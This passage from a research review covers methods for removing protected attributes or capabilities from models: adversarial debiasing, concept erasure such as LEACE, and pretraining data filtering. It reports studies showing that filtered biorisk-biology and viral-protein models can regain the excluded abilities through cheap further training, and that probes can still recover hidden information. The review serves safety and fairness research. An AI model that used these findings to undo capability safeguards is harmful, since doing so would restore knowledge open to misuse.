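In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) report similar leakage from a network that predicts a mouse's age from its gene activity. During training, the adversary's error rose and levelled off, as if the removal had worked. But logistic regression could recover other characteristics of the samples, although mostly less well as the adversary's weight increased. They suggest that the adversary may be too limited, or that some of these characteristics may be correlated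 with age.

### An adversary needs examples of what it should remove

If every face in the training set is labeled "White", the adversary can reach zero loss by always predicting that label with complete confidence. The gradients it sends back are then zero, so the encoder doesn't learn to hide race. Yet Song and Shmatikov's gender classifiers still revealed race when they were trained on faces of a single race. A developer therefore can't use an adversary to remove a distinction that first appears after deployment.

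Even when the training data contains the variation, someone has to label it. Orgad and Belinkov (2022), in *BLIND*, avoid labeling by training a second network to predict whether the main model will get each example right. If this is easy to predict, they assume the example contains a simple shortcut and give it less weight in training. On tweets from the collection that Elazar and Goldberg used for race, stronger reweighting generally made race harder to read from the representations, although training used no race labels. They did not test attributes that never varied in the training data.

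### What the method still achieves

Adversarial training reduced the plain probe's accuracy for all four of Elazar and Goldberg's pairs and all seven of Song and Shmatikov's networks. Some leftover information may not matter for Ganin and Lempitsky's original purpose, as long as the classifier works on the new images. Tohyama and colleagues got their best diagnostic results with a light adversary, although it didn't hide sex or race.

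Developers still use gradient reversal. *FedAU2* (2025) applies it to remove attributes such as gender and age from user representations in recommender systems. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) calls it the foundational strategy for adversarial debiasing in speech systems, but warns that training can be unstable and that removal is often incomplete.

Elazar and Goldberg advise developers to check the result with a separately trained network, preferably on unseen data. *TrustCLIP* (2026) does something similar for a related problem, preventing anyone from reconstructing an image from its representation. It reports that two networks that played no part in the training both fail to reconstruct images from the protected representations. But one of them was already poor at reconstructing images from unprotected ones. It scored 0.36 without protection and 0.45 with it, where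 a higher score means less like the original, so its failure is little evidence of how well the protection works.

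## What does concept erasure guarantee, and against whom?

Concept erasure is another way to remove a protected attribute, and developers usually apply it to a trained encoder's output. Some of its methods come with mathematical guarantees, which adversarial debiasing lacks, but each guarantee covers only certain predictors and data.

### Projecting out a direction

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, describe the earliest methods as finding one direction associated with the unwanted concept and subtracting it. The best-known example is from 2016, when Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for a gender direction in word vectors, using differences such as the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". If g is that direction, scaled to length 1, their edit changes the vector v of a gender-neutral word to

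v′ = v − (v·g)g.

After the edit, "nurse" no longer leans towards either end of the gender direction. But in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Gonen and Goldberg found that much of the bias was still recoverable. Words that had leaned the same way, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", were still close together. A classifier trained on some of these words could therefore predict which way others had originally leaned.

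Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) responded with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method that Elazar and colleagues used for amnesic probing. INLP trains a linear probe, projects out the directions it uses, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing.

INLP removes whatever its probes rely on, which may include more than the concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can rely on task features even when the concept's own features are enough to classify every example correctly. They assume that the probe maximises its margin, the distance from the dividing line to the nearest examples, and using a task feature as well can widen that margin.

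For example, suppose a representation has one number for profession (positive for nurses, negative for surgeons) and one for gender (positive for women, negative for men).

| Person | Before | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Female surgeon | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The second number alone separates women from men with a margin of 1. The sum of the two numbers separates them with a larger margin, about 1.41, so the probe uses the sum and INLP projects it out. Before the projection, a profession classifier could read the first number and ignore gender. Now the same classifier gives male nurses a 2 and female nurses a 0, and it can't tell female nurses from male surgeons. Gender is still partly readable, so INLP runs again, deletes the only direction left, and maps everyone to (0,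 0).

Kumar and colleagues report similar damage on four datasets. As the correlation between concept and task increased, INLP removed more of the task features, until the task classifier did no better than chance. When they started with a classifier that did not use the concept, INLP either made it use the concept or made it less accurate. This damage is also a problem for amnesic probing, because a drop in accuracy after deletion doesn't prove that the model was using the deleted property.

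### LEACE and its theorem

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, which calculates the edit directly from averages and covariances instead of training a probe. The method guarantees linear guardedness.

A representation Z linearly guards a concept S if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of S from Z has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Squared error and the cross-entropy used in logistic regression are convex.

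For a concept with two values, the theorem states that these three conditions are equivalent:

- Z linearly guards S.
- Both groups have the same average representation.
- Every number in Z has zero covariance with S.

The second and third conditions are equivalent because Cov(Z, S) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two groups' averages and p is the share of examples in group 1. With more than two groups, all their averages must be equal.

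Equal averages are enough because no linear predictor f can then do better than always predicting f(μ), where μ is the shared average. Since f is linear, its average output in each group is f(μ). Since the loss is convex, f's average loss in each group is at least the loss from always predicting f(μ).

If the averages differ, some linear predictor beats the best constant prediction. When a logistic regression starts at that constant, with all its weights at zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −Cov(Z, S). This is not zero, so a small step downhill lowers the loss.

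LEACE makes the averages equal with the edit

r(z) = z − Σ^{1/2} P Σ^{−1/2} (z − μ),

where μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the representation. Multiplying by Σ^{−1/2} rescales the representation so that every direction has variance 1 and no two are correlated. P picks out the part that lies along the directions that covary with the concept, and Σ^{1/2} returns that part to the original scale. The edit then subtracts it. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

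With two groups, there is only one direction to remove. Writing δ for μ₁ − μ₀, the formula simplifies to

r(z) = z − t(z)δ, where t(z) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The score t is on average exactly 1 higher in group 1 than in group 0, so subtracting tδ makes the two groups' averages equal.

For example, suppose the representation is (s + n, n), where s is the concept, equally often +1 and −1, and n is unrelated noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The average representations for s = +1 and s = −1 differ only in the first number. Deleting that number would erase s, but would change the representation by an average squared distance of 2. LEACE instead uses the second number to separate s from the noise in the first, and subtracts only s. With t = (z₁ − z₂)/2 = s/2 and δ = (2, 0), the edited representation is (n, n), and the average squared distance is 1.

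LEACE makes the smallest change, in expected squared distance, of any affine edit (multiplying the representation by a matrix and adding a constant) that achieves linear guardedness. We can split z − μ into tδ and a remainder that is uncorrelated with t. Any affine edit that closes the gap must subtract tδ, and it may also subtract something computed from the remainder. These two parts are uncorrelated, so their expected squared sizes add, and LEACE makes the second part zero. The same argument works for any length defined by an inner product, so LEACE is still the smallest edit if some dimensions count more than others.

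Other kinds of edit can be smaller. EleutherAI's *Free Form LEACE* derives the smallest edit when any function of the representation is allowed. EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE* describes a version that also uses each example's concept label, but warns that this version can make the concept easier for a nonlinear predictor to extract. Suppose a feature takes only whole-number values, with an average of 0 in one group and 0.3 in the other. Subtracting each group's average makes the averages equal, but every value in the second group is now 0.3 below a whole number, so a nonlinear predictor can identify the group.

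### A concept that LEACE leaves untouched

Suppose a representation has two numbers, each equally often +1 or −1, and the concept is the sign of their product.

| z₁ | z₂ | Concept (sign of z₁z₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | + |
| −1 | −1 | + |
| 1 | −1 | − |
| −1 | 1 | − |

Both groups average (0, 0), so the covariance with the concept is zero and the representation is already linearly guarded. A logistic regression can do no better than giving every point a 50% chance of "+". There is nothing for LEACE to subtract, so it returns the representation unchanged. But anyone who multiplies the two numbers recovers the concept perfectly. A neural network with two hidden units can also recover it, because |z₁ + z₂| is 2 for "+" and 0 for "−".

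Even some linear rules beat guessing here. Predicting "+" only when z₁ + z₂ is above 1 is right for three of the four points. The theorem still holds because it covers convex losses, and counting mistakes is not one. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AUROC, which depends on how a score ranks examples. A linear score can rank examples better than chance even when the group averages are equal.

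Something similar happens in real representations. After Kim and colleagues removed the linear information about sex from chest X-ray models, a small neural network could still predict a patient's sex almost perfectly.

### Erasing nonlinear information

To protect a concept against every predictor, an edit has to make the representation statistically independent of the concept. The whole distribution must then be the same in every group, not just the average. Three recent methods aim for this. They all use kernels, which are functions that score how similar two representations are. The Gaussian kernel, for example, is

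k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 when a and b are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The number σ sets how quickly it falls.

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses density matching. It measures the difference between two groups by adding the average similarity within each group and subtracting twice the average similarity between the groups. With a Gaussian kernel, this difference is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the product example with σ = 1, similarity averages 0.51 within each group and 0.14 between them, so the difference is about 0.75, even though the groups have the same mean. The method learns to keep the dimensions that make this difference as small as possible. In the example, it could keep only z₁, which is +1 and −1 equally often in both groups.

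The method assumes that all information about the concept lies in a linear subspace that it can delete. Training reduces an estimate of the difference between the groups, with no proof that it reaches zero. Matching distributions also worked poorly on strong linear signals, so Saillenfest and Lemberger got better results by applying a form of LEACE first.

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, uses a measure called HSIC. LEACE removes all covariance between the numbers in a representation and the concept. HSIC sums the squared covariances between the concept and a very large family of functions of those numbers. With a suitable kernel, this sum is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent. Obliviator trains a small network to reduce HSIC with the concept while keeping it high with the original representation, and with the task labels if they are available. It then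 selects functions of the network's output that preserve useful information without covarying with the concept, and passes them to the next round. The guarantee applies only if HSIC reaches zero. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that training only approximates the solution and that guaranteeing optimal nonlinear erasure remains an open problem.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a conditional autoencoder. An encoder turns the representation Z into an edited version Z′, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct Z from Z′ and the concept label S. Because the decoder receives the label separately, Z′ doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between Z′ and S.

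They prove that if Z′ is independent of S and the decoder reconstructs Z perfectly, then

I(Z; Z′) = H(Z | S).

Z′ keeps all the information in Z that remains once the concept is known. In the product example, Z′ could be z₁ alone, since the decoder can recover z₂ by multiplying z₁ by the label. Z contains 2 bits of information, the concept accounts for 1, and Z′ keeps the other. The proof assumes that the concept and other information independent of it together determine the representation, and that each combination gives a different representation.

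This theorem is more useful for showing what an ideal edit preserves than for certifying that a trained edit is safe. It assumes that Z′ is independent of the concept, which is what someone worried about leakage would want to establish.

In all three studies, researchers tried to erase gender from BERT's representations of short online biographies while preserving information about each person's profession. The Obliviator figures in the table come from Simai and colleagues' comparison.

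| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Density matching, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

Always guessing the more common gender is right about 54% of the time, so all the methods hid gender well from the probes. They differed much more in how much information about profession they preserved. The density-matching rows come from another study, which used different probes, so small differences between studies mean little. Simai and colleagues also report the best of five training runs for each configuration.

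The loss of useful information also depends on the model. When Akbari and colleagues used profession labels to erase gender from the representations of DeepSeek, a larger language model, profession accuracy fell only slightly. Density matching was less successful on tweets. Keeping 15 dimensions reduced a probe's accuracy on race from 88.0% to 57.2% (guessing gives 50%), but it also reduced sentiment accuracy from 75.8% to 70.2%. Two older methods hid race better and kept more information about sentiment.

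Each study tested its method against particular attackers. Saillenfest and Lemberger used neural networks from the scikit-learn software library. Akbari and colleagues used neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs) with a Gaussian kernel, and reported the highest accuracy from ten runs. In one of their experiments, with a simplified version of Obliviator, the neural networks did no better than guessing, while an SVM was right about 80% of the time. After Akbari and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions, the neural networks did about as well as the SVM. This shows that the networks had earlier failed to learn to extract information that was present.

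Simai and colleagues used a neural network with five hidden layers as their main attacker, and checked the results with a smaller network, an SVM and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On one set of tweets, the nearest-neighbour classifier predicted race with 57.3% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for the smaller network and 50.1% for guessing.

They also tested for dependence without training a classifier, by checking whether the HSIC between the edited representations and race was higher than it would be with shuffled race labels. They ran the test on 20 samples from each of two tweet datasets. With 1,000 tweets per sample, they found no dependence in any sample. With 5,000, they found it in 13 samples from one dataset and 10 from the other, when chance alone would produce about one in 20. So the edited representations still depended weakly on race.

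### The cost when concept and task are correlated

Take again two equal groups of authors, one with 80% positive tweets and the other with 20%. If a representation is independent of group, any classifier that uses it must call the same share of tweets positive in both groups. If that share is 50%, the classifier is wrong about at least 30% of each group's tweets. Other shares do no better on average. In general, if the positive shares are a and b, the highest possible accuracy is

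1 − |a − b| / 2.

Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on tweets with different amounts of skew. The table compares this theoretical ceiling with the sentiment accuracy they measured before erasure and after erasing until race could be predicted with 65% or 55% accuracy.

| Positive share in each group | Ceiling with full independence | Before erasure | Race readable at 65% | Race readable at 55% |
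|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 100% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60%, 40% | 90% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70%, 30% | 80% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80%, 20% | 70% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

With no skew, hiding race lowered performance on sentiment by less than one point. With the strongest skew, the drop was almost 15 points, far more than the ceiling alone requires. The ceiling assumes that the representation could reveal sentiment perfectly before race was hidden, which this one could not. Akbari and colleagues also suggest that a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of how race and the representation depend on each other, which makes it harder to find an edit that preserves sentiment.

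In a simulation by Simai and colleagues, erasure removed little information beyond what overlapped with the concept. They generated representations from three hidden numbers and tied one of them to the concept. As they strengthened the tie, erasure removed more of that number but kept nearly all of the other two.

Correlation also creates a problem for LEACE. He and colleagues consider a hospital that shares X-ray representations so that others can detect a collapsed lung, but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Suppose the representation is (d, s), where d is +1 if the patient has a collapsed lung, s is +1 if the patient has a tube, and each is −1 otherwise. Half the patients have a collapsed lung, half have a tube, and d and s are equal for 80% of patients. LEACE changes the representation to (d − 0.6s, 0).

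| Collapsed lung | Chest tube | Share of patients | First number after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40% | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | 10% | 1.6 |
| No | Yes | 10% | −1.6 |
| No | No | 40% | −0.4 |

Patients with and without tubes now both average zero, so the representation is linearly guarded. But the four kinds of patient have four different values, so anyone who sees this one number can tell both the diagnosis and whether the patient has a tube. Among patients with a collapsed lung, a value below 1 means the patient has a tube. LEACE has mixed information about the tube into a number that originally contained only the diagnosis.

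He and colleagues prove that no edit can fully avoid this conflict. Suppose an edit gives patients with the same diagnosis the same average representation whether or not they have tubes. Call this average m₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ for the others. Patients with tubes then average 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₀, and patients without them average 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀. These two averages are equal only if m₁ = m₀, but then the representation contains no linear information about the diagnosis. So an edit that hides the tube from linear predictors across all patients must either leave it linearly readable among patients with the same diagnosis or remove the linear information about the diagnosis.

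The problem also appeared when He et al. applied LEACE to four real image models, using 85 pairs of attributes from photographs of celebrities. In all four, the sensitive attribute could still be detected among people with the same task label. On real chest X-rays, chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure could easily have seemed successful, because an attacker using only the edited representations predicted tubes less well than someone who knew only the diagnosis.

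Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the averages separately for each diagnosis. In the example, it would delete s and keep d. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and leaked about as much as LEACE among patients with the same diagnosis. It does not hide what the diagnosis implies about the tube, which seems a sensible compromise if the recipient is allowed to know the diagnosis.

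### New data, missing labels and other layers

LEACE's guarantee is exact only on the data used to calculate the edit. He and colleagues point out that a logistic regression fitted to those same examples after the edit must have an AUROC of 0.5, so that result provides no evidence of protection on other data. The hospital has to test on new patients. If another hospital uses different scanners or treats different patients, its group averages may still differ from each other after the edit.

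Like adversarial debiasing, all of these methods need examples with concept labels, and they remove only what the labels measure. For example, the "race" labels for the tweets are based on a measure of dialect, so erasing "race" means erasing that measure. Density matching also requires separate groups, so it doesn't apply directly to a continuous quantity such as exact age. Akbari and colleagues note that people in different cultures may define a sensitive attribute differently, and that using an AI model to supply missing labels could introduce errors, whose effects they did not study.

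An attacker may also know how the edit works and be able to reverse it. Simai and colleagues demonstrated this with MiMiC, an edit that makes one group's averages and covariances match another's. They used it to make a language model's representations of toxic text resemble those of non-toxic text. New probes detected toxicity with 71.3% accuracy after the edit and 84.9% after the reversal, compared with 86.8% on the original representations. LEACE and density matching can't be reversed this way because they collapse at least one direction, which can make different representations identical.

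These edits protect only the representations they are applied to. The encoder's weights and earlier layers stay the same, and later layers can make leftover nonlinear information linearly readable again, as Elazar and colleagues found in BERT. Erasure therefore suits a hospital that shares only edited representations better than a developer that publishes a model's weights, because anyone with the encoder and the original images can compute the unedited representations.

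## Does leaving data out of training keep a capability out?

Data filtering tries to keep a model from learning about a subject, whereas adversarial debiasing and concept erasure try to hide information that the model's input contains. Filtering appeals especially to developers who publish their models' weights, because users can't simply switch it off.

Models trained without data on a subject are worse at it, often much worse. Whether they stay worse depends mainly on how much they can learn about it from the remaining data and whether someone later supplies what the developer left out.

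### How much gets past a filter

In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 5 billion parameters only on text suitable for American elementary schools, which they take to end with grade 5. They also trained a second model of the same size and design on unfiltered text. The text for both came from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages.

They first discarded documents in which more than 5% of the words are ones people usually learn after age 12. Classifiers trained on examples graded by another AI model then removed documents that looked too advanced. Simple rules removed documents with algebraic notation, such as exponents and roots, and a final pass removed documents with words that are much more common in advanced text. This left 88 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

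Li and colleagues checked the filter in three ways. On 460 passages from textbooks and recommended reading, it removed everything above grade 5 but kept only about 35% of the elementary passages. On 6,000 passages of more advanced text from an outside collection, it kept 2.48%, and only three of the passages it kept clearly contained out-of-scope ideas, such as negative temperatures. They then searched the filtered text for 126 technical phrases from the later curriculum, such as "kinetic energy", and found at least one of them in 0.09% of passages.

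These are good results, but 0.09% of 88 billion tokens is still about 80 million, assuming the matching passages are of average length. A passage can mention kinetic energy without explaining it, and the search would miss a passage that teaches the idea in other words. About 9% of the text in the last phase of training was problems and other material that an AI model had rewritten for elementary pupils, which is another possible source of leaks.

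Filtering by date has similar problems. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model meant to learn only from text written before 1931. The model still has some knowledge of the Second World War and the United Nations. They point out that documents can be misdated, and that old books can contain modern introductions and footnotes.

Models can learn from even short fragments of text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. In their own experiments, they tried to keep out medical knowledge by removing either whole documents or individual tokens. The strictest version of token filtering replaced each medical token with a blank marker and kept the rest of the document. For the same loss of medical ability,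 filtering tokens damaged the model's knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did.

### What filtered models lose

LittleLearner can explain that gravity pulls everything down, but it describes Schrödinger's cat as "a cat with two faces". It did much worse on science quiz questions beyond the elementary curriculum than on those within it, while its twin did about equally well on both. In maths, the gap between the models widened gradually. They performed similarly on much of grade 6, which is still largely arithmetic, but LittleLearner was far behind by grade 8.

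To check whether LittleLearner could solve the harder problems but rarely did, Li and colleagues gave both models 1,024 attempts at each. Scores improved little after about the first hundred attempts. The size of the remaining gap is unclear, because LittleLearner's grade 8 score is less than half its twin's in the main text but about two-thirds of it in the appendix.

The unfiltered twin was also weak at this level. In a separate test with 2-billion-parameter versions, the unfiltered model solved only 4.6% of problems beyond grade 5 on the first attempt, compared with 1.1% for the filtered one. When the researchers made each digit a separate token, the scores rose to 10.3% and 1.8%. The filter clearly made a difference, but a test that the unfiltered model mostly fails can't measure that difference precisely.

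Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models did about as well as chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in subjects unrelated to medicine. The researchers also calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered model. Matching the largest model trained with medical tokens removed would take about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train it, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. With both methods, the gap in computation was greater for larger models.

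In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, on data filtered to remove text on areas of biology that could be misused. Their stricter filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about this biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately, and did not get noticeably worse at other subjects. Ordinary multiple-choice questions were a less reliable test, because always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time on the original benchmark.

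Filtering has similar effects on models that process biological sequences instead of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn to fill in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without proteins from viruses. In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein, and the researchers calculated the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects. A value of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows how much this correlation rose between the smallest and largest models.

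| Proteins tested | Gain without filtering | Gain with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Larger filtered models were still better at viral proteins than smaller ones, but they were further behind unfiltered models of the same size. As they grew, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins, and almost exactly as much on other proteins.

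The results behind these averages differ greatly between kinds of virus. In the largest model, a single family accounted for about 78% of the lost ability to fill in missing amino acids. The unfiltered models also did best on this family, so there was more ability to lose. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design, which makes small differences between sizes uncertain.

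### Trying to restore the ability without the missing material

Li and colleagues tested three ways of extending LittleLearner's abilities beyond grade 5. They first compared versions with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. Larger models did better on elementary maths and somewhat better on grades 6 and 7, but all three models scored near zero on grade 8.

They then trained the 5-billion-parameter model further, first to imitate worked solutions to elementary problems and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful answers more likely. The reinforcement learning used only elementary problems for one version and an unfiltered mix for another. Both versions improved only slightly beyond grade 5, with no difference between them. The twin improved considerably more.

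During reinforcement learning, the researchers regularly narrowed the practice set to problems that LittleLearner already solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. This is sensible because a problem the model never solves gives it no successful answer to learn from. But it means the model practised mainly on what it could already sometimes do. The experiment shows that practice alone didn't take the model far beyond its earlier training, but it doesn't show that the model would fail to learn from a grade 8 textbook.

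Finally, Li and colleagues put three worked examples of each type of problem in the prompt. This helped a little with elementary maths but not beyond it. Written explanations of the method made no difference. They limit their conclusions to the prompts and amounts of training they tried, and note that the ability to learn from a prompt may be weaker in models of this size than in the largest ones.

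Examples in the prompt can sometimes take a model slightly beyond its training data. Levine and colleagues gave the models trained on old text some example functions in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a few problems, and the share solved rose slowly with model size. Every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt supplied nearly all of the answer. It included a function that shifts each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

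A filtered protein model recovered more from permitted data than LittleLearner did. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on measured effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, and its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of the gap with the original unfiltered model, but the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which remained 0.091 ahead. Perhaps the protein model gained more because viral and non-viral proteins share the same chemistry, whereas grade 8 maths depends on algebraic notation that LittleLearner's filter had removed.

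### Supplying the missing material

A model that never learned a fact may still be able to use it when a user provides it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each biology question, the models answered well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read about them. A test without such passages would therefore underestimate what the model could do with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues add that such a model may offer limited extra help, since a person could use the search tool directly.

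Putting the facts back into the weights takes more work. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the excluded kind of text, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training withstood. Maiwald and colleagues are less impressed, estimating that such training would cost less than $100 in computing, assuming someone already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 300 million tokens is not much, but think good data may be harder to obtain than computing power.

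The paper also acknowledges that its models are weaker than other open models of similar size, because training stopped soon after the unfiltered version reached 50% on the biology benchmark. The results may not carry over to much more capable models.

Further training on the excluded material restored almost all of the performance that protein models had lost. The most expensive case, a model with 3 billion parameters, required under $80 of computing, not counting the cost of finding and preparing the data. Larger models learned more from each step of this training, but they started further behind models of the same size trained on unfiltered data and cost more to restore.

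The amount of retraining data needed, as a share of the original training data, also rose with model size in the protein models, while Rathi and Radford found that it fell in their language models. Part of this disagreement may come from the measure, because a fixed amount of retraining is a smaller share of a larger original total. Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount.

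Removing knowledge after training is usually easier to undo than leaving it out of the training data. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, reversing token removal took 13 times as many tokens as reversing an unlearning method, and reversing document filtering took 1.5 times as many. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also trained a 1-billion-parameter model to predict medical text badly during its original training. Restoring its performance took over 20 times as many tokens as after filtering alone.

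### What probes find in filtered models

Rathi and Radford trained linear probes to tell medical tokens from others. The probes worked almost as well on models trained on filtered data as on models trained on unfiltered data. But probes on the filtered models did poorly at telling neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the first task may only require separating familiar from unfamiliar text. A model can therefore recognise a subject well without having learned much about it.

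Maiwald and colleagues used a probe to identify which distant parts of a protein's sequence touch when the protein folds. It used the model's attention weights, which set how much each position in the sequence draws on every other position. In the 3-billion-parameter model, filtering the training data lowered the probe's precision on viral proteins by only 2.8 percentage points. The loss on mutation effects looks much larger, although it was measured differently. On one set of viral proteins, the filtered model's correlation was 0.141, a little over half the unfiltered model's. A plausible explanation for the small loss on structure is that the model learned general rules of protein structure from the remaining proteins.

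*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger contrast in Evo 2, a model trained to predict genetic sequences. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants, from its training data. Wei and colleagues first tested the 7-billion-parameter version by comparing the probability it gave each mutated viral sequence with the mutation's measured effect. The average correlation was 0.034, which suggests the model had learned almost nothing useful about these mutations.

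The researchers then trained a linear probe on Evo 2's representations of 5,600 mutations with known effects. On about 148,500 other mutations, the probe reached a correlation of 0.159. A protein model trained without such filtering scored similarly, but the comparison favours Evo 2 because its probe had learned from labelled examples, while the researchers scored the protein model only by its own probabilities.

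A fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1 8B, a text model that was never trained on genomes. Wei and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on its representations and report that Evo 2 did 52.8% better. Llama must therefore have scored about 0.10 (0.159 / 1.528), or about two-thirds of Evo 2's score.

The probe can learn a good deal from the labels themselves. The test mutations came from the same 14 experiments as the training mutations, so the probe could learn patterns specific to those experiments, such as which parts of a sequence tolerate changes. Holding out whole experiments would test whether it had learned anything more general. A probe on an untrained copy of Evo 2 would help show how much of the remaining advantage comes from Evo 2's training.

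Both correlations are low. Squaring them gives the share of variation that a linear prediction accounts for, about 2.5% for Evo 2 and 1.1% for the control. Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and say that their findings do not show a real-world threat. They also conclude that Evo 2's representations already encode relevant knowledge. The comparison with the control supports the weaker claim that Evo 2's representations are somewhat more useful than a text model's for predicting these effects.

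In a smaller test on another property, the best layer of Evo 2 reached a correlation of 0.46, compared with about 0.26 for the text model. But the test had only 332 examples, all from one type of virus, and no separate data for choosing the layer.

The low score from Evo 2's own probabilities is still not good evidence that its representations are uninformative. Those probabilities reflect how typical a sequence is under the model. For an unfamiliar kind of sequence, typicality may have little to do with whether a mutation is harmful.

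Evo 2 and LittleLearner seem to give opposite results partly because they were tested so differently. Evo 2's probe had thousands of labelled examples and only had to predict one number slightly better than chance. LittleLearner had to solve maths problems, often in several steps, after at most a few examples of each type. A probe might find information relevant to grade 8 maths in LittleLearner's representations, and Evo 2 might fail at any task that requires more than ranking mutations.

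### How much the remaining data teaches

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) withheld one skill at a time to examine what the remaining data contributes. In their main experiment, models learned chess by predicting the next move in recorded games. The researchers kept the full games as input but did not train the models to predict replies to check, an attack on the king that the player must deal with immediately.

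With 64 million parameters, such a model gave 48% of its probability to moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. But among the legal replies, the move it ranked highest was the one actually played in 64% of positions. The fully trained model managed 68%, and chance would give 30%. Ordinary positions had taught the model to choose among legal replies almost as well as the fully trained model, but not that it must respond to check.

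In this experiment, the models' input still included replies to check. Marosi and Antal therefore also trained models only on games without checks. These models ranked the played move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for fully trained models.

When the researchers restored the missing training examples, the chess models reached a set level of skill with less than 1% of the data that new models needed. Counting preparatory training on other data raises this to between 3.1% and 7.5%. To check whether the chess models simply learned any new rule quickly, the researchers made an arbitrary rule by scrambling the labels of the moves. It was about as hard for new models to learn as the real rule, but the chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn it as they did for the real rule. Most of the reduction in data was therefore specific to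 the withheld skill, which fits the definition of a latent capability.

They also derived a formula for how much a filter weakens a skill. Suppose a developer keeps a share f of the examples that teach it, and let τ be how much the rest of the data teaches compared with the full set of those examples. The odds of a correct answer, compared with those of a fully trained model that is equally good at everything else, are then

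(f + τ) / (1 + τ).

For the chess skill, τ was about 0.15 in weaker models and 0.0145 in stronger ones. The table shows the formula's results for a perfect filter and for one that misses 1% of the examples.

| Model | Odds with a perfect filter | Odds if 1% gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker (τ = 0.15) | 13.0% | 13.9% |
| Stronger (τ = 0.0145) | 1.4% | 2.4% |

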